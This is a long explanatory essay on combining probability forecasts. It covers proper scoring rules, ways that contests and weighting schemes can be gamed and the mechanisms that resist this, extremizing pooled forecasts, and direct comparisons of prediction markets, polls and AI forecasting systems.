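Testing a model on old questions is faster but may measure memory instead of forecasting. Hanea and Nane insist that experts must not know the answers to seed questions, but a model may have read them in its training data. If it learned from news reports that a bridge opened in May, its confident forecast of that opening is no evidence that it can predict when the next bridge will open. Using only questions that resolved after its training data ends avoids this problem, unless the model can find the answers online.

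A good record also doesn't show whether two AI systems are copies, since copies would earn the same score. If the two systems in the bridge question are copies, counting them once lowers the inverse-Brier result from 0.68 to 0.65.

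## Can a track record be gamed or faked?

In the bridge market, Carla the ferry owner could expect to lose about 41 units by making the bridge look late. In a prediction poll, the same lie would hurt her score instead, which is a smaller penalty. If she knows the true chance is 0.66 and reports 0.40, her expected Brier score worsens by (0.66 − 0.40)², or 0.068. Under the multiplicative rule in the previous section, she would lose about 3% of her weight.

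### What a proper score rewards

The Brier score is proper, which means that a forecaster who cares only about their expected score does best by reporting the probability they believe. Infinitely many other scores have this property. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives a general recipe that starts with any smooth, bowl-shaped curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 and the straight line that touches it at the forecast. The score is the line's height at the outcome, 0 or 1, and higher is better. An honest forecaster's expected score is the curve's height at the probability they believe. The line for any other forecast passes below the curve at that point, so misreporting always lowers the expected score.

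Near the point of contact, though, the line and the curve are almost the same height, so a small lie barely worsens the expected score. Under the Brier score, a forecast ten percentage points away from one's belief adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty.

Honesty is also safe only if rewards change in a straight line with the score. Suppose a newspaper pays a bonus to anyone who scores below 0.05 on the bridge question. Ben puts the probability at 0.70, which scores 0.09 at best, so he can't earn the bonus by reporting honestly. If he reports 0.80 instead, he believes he has a 70% chance of earning it.

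### When only the winner gets a prize

Contests with a single prize have the same problem. When all five contributors report honestly on the bridge, the AI systems tie for first place if it opens, and Carla wins if it stays shut. Ben can't win either way, but if he reports 0.81 instead, he wins if the bridge opens, and his expected Brier score worsens only from 0.21 to 0.22.

People do game forecasting contests. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball contest run by Kaggle, a data science site. He had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

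*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a clear leader in a forecasting contest can gain by understating her confidence, even when there are many questions. Exaggeration, by contrast, is commonly believed to stop helping once a contest has enough questions. Suppose one forecaster knows that the likelier outcome of every question has a 90% chance, while her rivals say 0.50 throughout. If she reports 0.90, she beats them when the likelier outcome occurs on more than 70% of the questions. If she reports 0.70, she needs it to occur on more than only 60%. Over ten questions, this raises her chance of winning from 93% to 99%. Over a hundred, she would almost certainly win either way, so she gains very little by understating. The paper also finds that two contestants will stay close to honest if each has a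 real chance of winning and is unsure how good the other is.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Their own method is a lottery. Each of n forecasters receives a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score, and wins with probability

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

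If the bridge opens, each AI system has about a 22% chance of winning the prize, Ben 21%, Ana 19% and Carla 14%. Ben's chance rises linearly with his own score, so he has no reason to exaggerate.

A single lottery often picks the wrong person, so for contests with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty as the number of questions grows, but very slowly. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that with n forecasters, even a perfect one with very poor rivals wins each lottery only 2/n of the time.

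Their formulas show how many more questions the lottery needs. Suppose an organiser with 100 contestants wants a 95% chance of choosing someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. If everyone were honest, picking the contestant with the best total score would guarantee this after about 1,500 questions. The lottery needs about 440,000 to guarantee the same. These are worst-case figures, and a real contest might need far fewer questions. Frongillo and colleagues also offer a compromise that keeps forecasts close to honest and needs far fewer questions than the lottery.

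Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, partly because organisers dislike leaving the result to chance. Their alternative scores each person against the best combination of everyone else's forecasts, which the organiser works out once the outcomes are known. On real forecasting data, this predicted people's performance on new questions better than ordinary scoring did, but its effect on honesty is hard to analyse. It could also favour AI systems that have copies in the pool, because the combination each system is scored against would leave out its own forecast but include its copy's.

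### Weights that keep forecasters honest

Forecasters who want influence can also have a reason to misreport. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that multiplicative weights sometimes reward lying, because each person's share of the weight depends on how everyone else scores. Suppose three forecasters have equal weights. Two report a probability of 0, and the third believes it is 0.50. A good score raises her share more if the event happens, because the others then lose weight. Under the previous section's rule, her best report is about 0.54, but it raises her expected share only from 36.36% to 36.38%.

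Freeman and colleagues remove even this incentive with a different update:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own Brier score − weighted average Brier score)).

The number η sets how fast the weights change. The weights always add to 1 without rescaling, and each participant's new weight is a linear function of their own score. If η is 0.5 and everyone starts with 20%, Carla's weight falls to 17.8% and each AI system's rises to 21.0% after the bridge opens.

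The honest rule has a weaker guarantee than the multiplicative rule. Over T questions with n forecasters, its total regret is at most 2√(T ln n), which is about 41 for five forecasters and 267 questions, compared with 3.22 for the multiplicative rule. In tests on two seasons of American football forecasts, with 267 games each, the honest rule did almost exactly as well as one standard multiplicative method and worse than another. Every method received the same forecasts, so the tests couldn't measure any benefit from honesty.

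This rule works for forecasters who care only about their next weight. In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) used repeated lotteries to make honest reporting the best strategy for forecasters who plan further ahead. Their limit on regret grows roughly with √(Tn), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of forecasters, so it is much weaker when there are many forecasters.

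### Starting again under a new name

All these rules assume that people keep the same account. After 100 questions under the multiplicative rule, Carla has 0.2% of the weight. If she opens a new account and the site gives newcomers an equal share, her weight rises to 20%, and the pooled probability falls from 0.73 to 0.67.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in a 2001 paper on "cheap pseudonyms". When new names are free, a community can't treat known offenders worse than strangers, because offenders can return under new names. It has to give newcomers little trust until they earn it, which is unfair to the honest ones. Charging for entry also discourages people from changing names, but it excludes those who can't pay. A trusted body could instead issue each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym.

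Limiting each person to one name helps less with AI systems, because a developer who replaces a bot that has a poor record may have either built a better forecaster or just renamed the old one.

### Entering a hundred bots

A developer can also enter many bots and keep the one with the best record. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows how well this can work. Suppose the true probability is 0.50 on each of 100 questions. A perfect forecaster always says 0.50 and scores 0.25. An unskilled bot says 0.40 or 0.60 at random, so it scores 0.16 or 0.36 on each question and 0.26 on average. The bot's average over 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the bot has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

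Among 100 such bots, the luckiest typically does about 2.5 standard deviations better than average:

0.26 − 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.235.

This bot appears to be better than the perfect forecaster, and the multiplicative rule would give it about twice the weight, although its expected score on the next 100 questions is 0.26. With a record of 1,000 questions, the luckiest bot would score about 0.252, slightly worse than the perfect forecaster.

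On a short test, a developer can fake a good track record more reliably by entering bots with deliberately different answers than by having them guess at random. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. If the developer enters 1,024 bots, each giving a different pattern with full confidence, one of them must get a perfect score.

Large contests can produce lucky winners without any cheating. Aldous simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from 0 to 0.30. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won. The best contestants gave nearly identical answers, while weaker ones varied enough for some to get lucky. The result depends on some contestants being almost perfect and everyone's errors being independent. When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, better contestants won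 more often.

Organisers can limit entries, as Kaggle's basketball contest did by allowing each participant two models, but this works only if they know who owns each account. They can also choose the best entrants on one set of questions and judge them on another. This matters when there are many entrants, such as the 274 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, because the records of any top ten will probably be partly due to luck.

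### Easy questions and borrowed answers

Someone who knows only how often it rains can score 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of questions.

Suppose a site lets people choose which questions to answer. Carla opens a new account and picks a hundred questions about events that each have a 2% chance of happening, such as whether a particular mayor will resign this week. If she always answers 0.02, her expected Brier score is about 0.02. Inverse-Brier weights then give her 67% of the influence on the bridge question, and the pooled probability drops from 0.68 to 0.51.

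Comparing people only with others who answered the same questions prevents this, and so do the contribution weights in the previous section. With either method, a good forecaster can still earn a strong record honestly and then lie about the one question that affects her ferry.

Copying is another way to get a good record without knowing much. The runner-up in the 2010 World Cup contest at MacKay's university department submitted probabilities based on bookmakers' odds and finished only 0.002 behind MacKay, who won. Copying also distorts the pool. If Ben switches to the AI systems' 0.80, the plain average rises from 0.66 to 0.68. A site can hide forecasts until the deadline, but forecasters can still copy from outside sources.

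### Agreeing on a common answer

Forecasters can also cooperate. Suppose a sponsor pays each of the five bridge forecasters more for a lower Brier score. If they all report their average, 0.66, their scores total 0.58 instead of 0.69 if the bridge opens, and 2.18 instead of 2.29 if it stays shut. Averaging lowers their total by 0.11 either way, as explained in the first section, and they can share the extra money.

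Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, showed that under the usual proper scoring rules, forecasters who disagree can always profit by coordinating their reports. A website that gathers forecasts could do the same by paying its members for their honest forecasts, submitting the average under every member's name and keeping the difference.

Collusion leaves the plain average at 0.66, but Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) point out in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* that the sponsor can no longer see whether the experts disagreed, give them different weights or learn who is most accurate. The colluders can also choose from a range of false reports. In one of the paper's examples, three experts who believe 40%, 50% and 90% make a sure profit by jointly reporting anything from about 55% to 63%.

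*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020) offered a partial solution that requires reports to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Neyman and Roughgarden removed that restriction. With m forecasters, their contract pays each one

own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average forecast + α × probability the others' average gave to the outcome.

A forecaster acting alone can't change the last two terms, so honest reporting is still their best strategy. The first two terms together make a colluding group's total pay depend only on its average report. With a suitable constant α, the third term ensures that the group loses money under at least one outcome if it changes this average.

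The drawback is that each person's pay depends heavily on other people's forecasts. With five forecasters, the score of the others' average forecast counts 16 times as much as a person's own score, and with 100 it counts 9,801 times as much. The contract also rules out only guaranteed gains, so a group might still raise its expected pay. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) addresses this gap with two further mechanisms.

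### Betting on one's own score

The "sybilproof" betting scheme of Lambert and colleagues combines stake and score. Each person submits a forecast and a wager, and the scheme redistributes the wagers. In the version that Freeman and colleagues describe, each person receives

wager × (1 − own Brier score + wager-weighted average Brier score).

Nobody can lose more than their wager, and honesty maximises the expected payout. If the five bridge contributors wager all their money and the bridge opens, the weighted average score is 0.249, Carla's 600 units become 533, and each AI system's 100 become 121. If the bridge stays shut, Carla has 689 and each AI system has 67.

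The scheme removes the gain from splitting a wager among false names, and it also resists several of the attacks above. Carla can't recover money she has already lost by taking a new name. Someone who enters 100 unskilled bots must fund all of them, so the losing bots' losses offset the lucky bot's winnings. The owner could still advertise the lucky bot's record elsewhere.

However, a forecaster can profit by copying others. Suppose a newcomer sees the five forecasts, wagers 100 units and reports their wager-weighted average, 0.53. The newcomer gets back 102.6 units whether or not the bridge opens. Neyman and Roughgarden describe a modified scheme that prevents this by comparing each person's score with the score of the others' combined forecast.

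If the wagers also set the weights, Carla can expect to lose less by lying than she would in the market. Reporting 0.40 when she knows the true chance is 0.66 gives the same pooled probability of 0.53, but her expected loss is about 14 units instead of 41.

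## When should an average be pushed toward certainty?

Any weighted average lies between the lowest forecast and the highest, but sometimes the best answer is outside that range. Neyman gives the example of a coin that someone will flip tomorrow. Its chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so the starting forecast is 1/2. Two experts each watch one practice flip land heads and raise their forecasts to 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right combined forecast is 3/4. The linear pool and the log-odds pool give 2/3 in both cases.

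A small change to the set-up gives another answer. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014), someone draws a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one, and experts forecast whether it is the two-headed coin. As before, an expert who sees one flip land heads says 2/3. If two experts each see a different flip land heads, the right combined forecast is 4/5, because each head doubles the odds. Two forecasts of 2/3 can therefore call for a combined forecast of 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, and the forecasts alone don't show which is right.

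Extremizing, which pushes the pooled forecast further toward 0 or 1, is a bet that at least some of the evidence was separate.

### Why averages are too cautious

In 2010 the statisticians Ranjan and Gneiting proved that if several forecasters are each well calibrated but don't always agree, any weighted average of two or more of their forecasts is underconfident, meaning it is too close to how often such events happen overall.

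The coin shows why. Over many such coins, with the experts watching different flips, their average forecast is 2/3 when both see heads, 1/2 when they see one of each, and 1/3 when both see tails. The next flip lands heads 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of the time. The true chances are thus more spread out than the averages. For calibrated forecasters with equal weights, the size of the mismatch is

average variance of the individual forecasts / variance of their average.

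Here the ratio is (1/36) / (1/54), or 1.5, so a 10-point rise in the average goes with a 15-point rise in the true chance. The ratio is above 1 whenever the forecasters sometimes disagree, because their movements partly cancel in the average.

Switching to the median or the log-odds pool doesn't remove the problem. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that if forecasters use their information accurately, no rule that always stays strictly between the smallest and largest forecast can capture everything they know.

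In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) name two causes of excessive caution in averaged forecasts. One is random error on a scale that stops at 0 and 1. Someone whose best judgment is 0.95 can err upward by at most 0.05 but downward by much more. If two such people err in opposite directions by equal amounts in log-odds and say 0.99 and 0.81, their average is about 0.90 rather than 0.95. Averaging their log-odds instead largely avoids this.

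The other cause affects the mean, the median and the log-odds pool. Careful forecasters know they have seen only part of the evidence, so they stay closer to 0.50. Each is right to do so, but the group has seen more than any one member.

### Multiplying the log-odds

The usual correction turns a pooled probability p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a is the extremizing factor. This is the same as multiplying the log-odds of p by a. A factor of 1 changes nothing, a larger one moves the forecast away from 0.50, and one between 0 and 1 moves it back.

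Pooling the bridge forecasts in log-odds gives a probability of 0.67 (log-odds 0.724). Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 raises them to 1.086 and the probability to about 0.75. This improves the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.064 if the bridge opens, but worsens it from 0.454 to 0.559 if the bridge stays shut. The change therefore improves the expected score only if the true chance of opening is above 0.71, halfway between 0.67 and 0.75.

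This formula treats 0.50 as everyone's starting point, which is often wrong. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends pushing away from the base rate instead, meaning how often such events usually happen. Suppose 80% of similar bridges open on schedule. The pooled forecast of 0.67 is then pessimistic, and pushing it away from 0.80 by the same factor of 1.5 lowers it to 0.60, whereas pushing it away from 0.50 raises it to 0.75.

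The same paper finds that it can be better to make an average less extreme. Its method moved the average in that direction in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set, and much more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

### How much evidence do the forecasters share?

Satopää and colleagues built a model that links the size of the correction to how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. In the model, all the relevant information is a pool of tiny pieces, some of which count for the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees some of the pieces, adds them up and reports the correct probability given that sum.

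In the simplest version, each of N forecasters sees a share δ of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction λ of their pieces in common. The model uses probits, a scale that closely resembles log-odds. The right factor for the average probit is

g × √((1 − δ) / (1 − gδ)), where g = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

If each of the five bridge forecasters has seen a tenth of the relevant information, the results are:

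| Overlap between any two forecasters | Factor | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 0.78 |
| 0% | 6.71 | 0.998 |

An average needs no push toward certainty when all the forecasters have the same evidence, but five moderate forecasts justify near-certainty when none of their evidence overlaps. Real groups fall between these extremes, and small differences in overlap greatly change how far the average should be pushed.

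The model can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts on a single question. Forecasts far from 0.50 suggest that people know a lot, and similar forecasts suggest that they know the same things. On 123 questions answered by the Good Judgment Project's elite "superforecasters", this method gave a Brier score of 0.123, against 0.132 for the plain average and 0.128 for the log-odds pool. The method doesn't use past outcomes, so overfitting can't explain the gain, though both the gain and the set of questions are small. Agreement also doesn't always mean that people share information, since people with separate evidence will agree if it points the same way.

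Satopää and colleagues also report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. That fits the model, because team members are well informed and share what they find.

### A factor for the worst case

Someone who doesn't know how much the experts' evidence overlaps could choose a factor that does reasonably well however the evidence is arranged. A forecaster with all the experts' evidence would have a lower squared error than the starting forecast. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, work out what share of that improvement a pooling rule can guarantee.

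Without further assumptions, no formula for pushing an average toward certainty is guaranteed to improve it. Suppose two experts each see a different coin flip and are asked whether the flips match. Together they know the answer, but each alone can only say 1/2, and no formula can recover the answer from those two forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume, roughly, that each extra expert's evidence adds less than the previous expert's did.

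With two experts, trusting one at random then guarantees 50% of the possible improvement, averaging guarantees 71%, and averaging followed by extremizing guarantees 76%. With five experts, these figures fall to 20%, 34% and 41%. The recommended extremizing factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

These results concern estimates of any quantity, and the correction multiplies the distance between the average and the starting forecast. It can give impossible answers when applied directly to probabilities. With a multiplier of √3, for example, a starting forecast of 0.50 and an average of 0.90 would give 1.19. Forecasters who use √3 therefore usually apply it to log-odds, which the proof doesn't cover.

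### The dispute over Metaculus

Sevilla tested this approach on 899 resolved Metaculus questions in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021). With more weight on recent forecasts, the log-odds pool had a Brier score of 0.116. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor improved it to 0.111, as did a factor of 1.55 chosen with the outcomes already known. Pushing away from 36%, the share of these questions that ended in "yes", gave 0.106, but nobody could have known that share exactly in advance. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily improved the score more than the factor did, since the log-odds pool scored 0.130 without that weighting.

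Simon M, who wrote the script that Sevilla's test built on, had argued against extremizing these forecasts. By the site's own measure, the Metaculus community had been 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since, so a factor that corrected the old forecasts might make new ones worse. He also pointed out that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, so finding one proves little. When he chose the factor from the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones, the extremized forecasts were barely distinguishable from the plain log-odds pool over about 200 questions.

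He thought extremizing made less sense where forecasters can see one another's numbers, as on Metaculus, because they have already taken in some of what the others know. In the partial-information model, their information overlaps more, so the extremizing factor is smaller.

Neyman told Sevilla that the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data, not from the worst-case theory. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a community's past underconfidence will last. Sevilla's rule of thumb, in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, is to consider extremizing when a community's past pooled forecasts were underconfident, and to try factors that would have worked on those forecasts. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with a new group, which has no past forecasts to check.

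### Asking what other people will say

Forecasts alone can't show whether two experts watched the same flip, but asking each expert to predict the other's answer can help. Neyman traces this idea to a payment scheme that Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. The scheme rewards people for predicting others' answers accurately and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted.

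Prelec, Seung and McCoy later turned this into a rule for choosing between answers, which picks the "surprisingly popular" one. Suppose a crowd must say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 60% say yes because Philadelphia is the famous city. They expect 90% of people to agree with them. The 40% who say no know about Harrisburg, but also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is

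0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%.

Only 60% said yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it. A majority vote would give the wrong answer, and extremizing the majority's view would make the error worse.

Palley and Soll's pivoting method applies the same idea to numerical estimates. Suppose a large crowd estimates how many days remain until the bridge opens. Everyone has read an article that says 70, and each person also has private information, which averages 50, the correct answer. If people give the article and their own information equal weight, their average estimate is 60. The article has too much influence because the average counts it once for every reader.

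Each person is then asked to predict the crowd's average. They know that everyone has read the article, and their own estimate is their best guess about what other people's private information shows. On average they predict

0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65.

The predictions are closer to the article than the estimates are, and this gap shows the direction of the shared error. The simplest version of pivoting moves the average estimate away from the predictions by the size of the gap, from 60 to 55. Someone who knew that people had given their private information half the weight would divide the gap by 0.5 and reach 50. Since that weight can't exceed 1, the simple version never overshoots in this model.

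Pivoting moves the answer away from the evidence people share, rather than from a fixed starting point as ordinary extremizing does. If that starting point were 40 days, extremizing would raise the crowd's estimate of 60 days, moving it even further from the truth.

The extra question also gives manipulators another way to shift the pooled forecast. Suppose the other four bridge forecasters correctly predict an average of 0.66, and Carla claims to expect 1.00. The average prediction rises to 0.73, and pivoting lowers the pooled forecast from 0.66 to 0.59, although nobody has changed their own forecast. A site can discourage this by scoring the predictions against the actual average, which it knows at once, without waiting for the bridge's outcome.

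Other methods ask people only one question. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) looks for an informed minority in the shape of the forecasts, such as a few that trail off to one side of the main group. Carla's 0.40 fits that description, but she could have given it because she has read the inspection report or because she is protecting her ferry.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) estimates how different language models' answers are related by asking the models many questions, without knowing the correct answers. It also examines why the traditional second-question methods can fail when the models differ from one another.

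### When everyone makes the same mistake

Extremizing assumes that forecasters who agree have used at least partly separate evidence. Suppose all five bridge forecasters relied on the same faulty construction schedule and said 0.80, when the true chance was 0.50. A factor of 1.5 turns their average into 0.89. The expected Brier penalty for the error grows from 0.09 to 0.15, and the new number looks more authoritative than any of the five forecasts. Adding copies of an AI would make the same evidence look even more widely supported.

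The correction also magnifies the effect of a lie. Carla's report of 0.001 in the first section lowered the plain log-odds pool by 31 percentage points. With a factor of 1.5, the same report lowers the result by 45 percentage points, from 0.75 to 0.30.

### Recalibrating AI forecasts

AI forecasts may need pushing toward 0 or 1 even when no evidence is missing. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge, for example by giving 0.60 when something like 0.85 would be justified. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this. Their system averaged ten runs on each question, and multiplying the log-odds of the average by √3 improved its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

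The formula is the same as before, but the justification is different. Ten runs of one model may find different news articles, but they share the model's biases. If its forecasts are always too close to 0.50, even a single run needs correcting. The correction moves a forecast on the wrong side of 0.50 further from the outcome. Most of the benefit came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, where the system was on the right side of 0.50 but too close to it.

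A scaling factor that suits one model may not suit another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried the same kind of scaling on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, a 2025 model. Its Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542, and its forecasts on related questions became less consistent. Scaling can cause such inconsistency when it is applied to each forecast separately. If three candidates each have a one-third chance of winning, multiplying the log-odds by √3 lowers each chance to 0.23, so the three add up to 0.69 instead of 1.

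Yuan and colleagues got better results by training a small model to reconcile forecasts on related questions after reading the reasoning behind them. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the reasoning, so most of the gain depended on information that the probabilities alone didn't contain.

Fitting the correction to a model's own past forecasts is safer than borrowing √3. The usual method, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), it improved the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, from 0.146 to 0.129, and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.157 to 0.139. The human baseline was still much better, at 0.061. Platt scaling normally keeps a model's forecasts in the same order, so it can't help a model that gives the wrong events high probabilities. It didn't change how well Claude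 ranked events that happened above events that didn't.

The right correction can also vary by subject for a single model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. The researchers therefore tried fitting a separate adjustment for each source, and kept those adjustments small unless the data strongly supported larger ones.

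## Which methods have been most accurate in direct tests?

The best evidence on markets, polls and AI systems comes from tests that use different methods to forecast the same events. The largest tests of human forecasters took place in the US intelligence tournament that the Good Judgment Project competed in.

### Markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and others, 2017) covers two seasons and 261 events. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. Random assignment matters because better forecasters might otherwise prefer one system.

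Whether markets or polls were more accurate depended on how the researchers combined the poll forecasts. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But team polls were more accurate than the market when a formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the result for underconfidence.

A plain average counts a forecast from two months ago as much as one from this morning, and a well-informed person's forecast as much as anyone else's. A market price avoids both problems, and the formula reduced them.

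The polls' biggest advantage came at the start of long-running questions. Poll forecasters give up nothing by answering early, but Atanasov and colleagues suggest that traders may prefer to spend their money on questions that will pay out sooner.

The market in the 2017 paper was an auction, in which each trade needs someone to take the other side. In the tournament's third season, the project also randomly assigned over 1,300 people to either an auction or a market with Hanson's automated trading program. Across 147 questions, Hanson's design scored 0.211 and the auction 0.245. (This tournament's scores use the doubled Brier scale, where lower is better and always answering 0.50 on a yes/no question scores 0.50.) The auction did worst on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened, as Hanson had expected.

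A poll that beats an auction market might therefore not beat a better-designed one. In the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues compared team polls with markets that used Hanson's design on 136 questions. They ran each system once with ordinary forecasters and once with an elite group who had finished in the top 2% of their condition in an earlier season.

| Group | People | Brier score (doubled scale) | Brier score (single-outcome scale) |
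|---|---|---|---|
| Elite poll | 139 | 0.156 | 0.078 |
| Elite market | 122 | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| Ordinary poll | 430 | 0.203 | 0.102 |
| Ordinary market | 404 | 0.215 | 0.108 |

The polls scored better than the markets by 0.015 on average, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The elite crowds scored better than the ordinary ones by 0.045, or about 21%, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing people by their record therefore made about three times as much difference as choosing between a market and a poll, even though the elite crowds were less than a third the size of the ordinary ones.

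Polling elite forecasters also made more difference than the formula. Among ordinary forecasters, the full formula improved the poll's score from 0.228 for a plain average to 0.203, while the plain average of the elite poll scored 0.166. The researchers then drew ten samples, each with only two of the ten elite teams, or 24 to 28 people. In every sample, the plain average beat the weighted forecast of the whole ordinary crowd.

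Elite and ordinary crowds were about equally well calibrated. The elite crowds were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, a skill that extremizing can't supply.

### How far the tournament results can be trusted

The researchers assigned ordinary forecasters to markets and polls at random, but not the elite ones. Of the 107 people who had been in the elite group the year before, 85 chose the poll and 22 the market. Most newly promoted people stayed with the kind of system they knew, so 82 of the elite market's 122 traders came straight from ordinary markets. In the previous season, returning elite forecasters had scored better than newcomers. The elite poll's small lead over the elite market may therefore come from its members' greater experience.

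The poll also benefited from extremizing, which nobody had applied to the market prices. When the researchers applied the elite poll's extremizing factor of 1.32 to the elite market's prices, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, which removed most of the gap between the market and the poll.

These markets used play money and equal starting budgets, so the results can't show how a poll would compare with a market where a few rich traders or insiders bet real money. They do suggest that profits can identify talent when budgets start equal, because people who joined the elite group for their market profits later did as well in polls as those who joined for their Brier scores.

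### Asking traders what they believe

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same people take part in both a market and a poll. Before each trade on a geopolitical event, traders had to report how likely they thought the event was, from 0 to 100. The researchers could then compare the market price with the stated beliefs of the people who had set it.

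When the researchers used formulas from earlier work to combine the stated beliefs, the result was at least as accurate as the price. Combining beliefs and prices was significantly more accurate than using prices alone.

Stated beliefs can add information to a market price because limited money or caution stops traders before they have fully corrected a price they think is wrong. In theory, they would keep trading for profit until the price was right, and their stated beliefs would add nothing. Suppose that at a price of 0.60, one trader believes 0.65 and another believes 0.95, and each buys 50 contracts because that is all they can afford. Their trades are identical, so only their stated beliefs show that the second trader thinks the price is much further off.

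The extra question is easy to add to a market, but unless the market scores the stated beliefs, Carla could report 0.01 for the bridge without risking any money.

### Where AI forecasters stand now

The team of bots on Metaculus quickly drew nearly level with the team of professionals. Wilson measures the gap as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 in the next three contests in his series. They trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026.

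A gap of 20 points means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.70, the bots typically gave it about 0.57. If the gap were 0.26 points, the bots would give it 0.698.

Individual professionals still did a little better than individual bots. In a combined summer ranking, people took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compared the teams in the spring contest on 99 questions. To avoid picking bots that were lucky on those questions, Wilson chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, which the professionals didn't answer.

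An AI system has also won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that ranks people and machines together. De Neufville reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20. They took the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and no AI had won before. De Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, compared such results to exhibition matches. A lucky entrant can also win a large contest, so the Cup is weaker evidence than Wilson's comparison of teams.

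Whether AI has caught up with superforecasters is still disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves. It described a case in which superforecasters rightly held steady when the Federal Reserve had given no real signal. It also said language models hadn't matched its superforecasters in client work, though it admitted the sample was small.

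Good Judgment has an interest in the answer. It also cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which no longer fits the 2026 results. But its point about market prices matters when combining AI forecasts with those prices, because an AI that only repeats the price adds no information.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the AIA Forecaster, a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents research a question separately, and each gives a probability. The researchers tried several ways of combining the ten answers on 498 ForecastBench questions, scored on the single-outcome scale:

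| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A language model picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A language model reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
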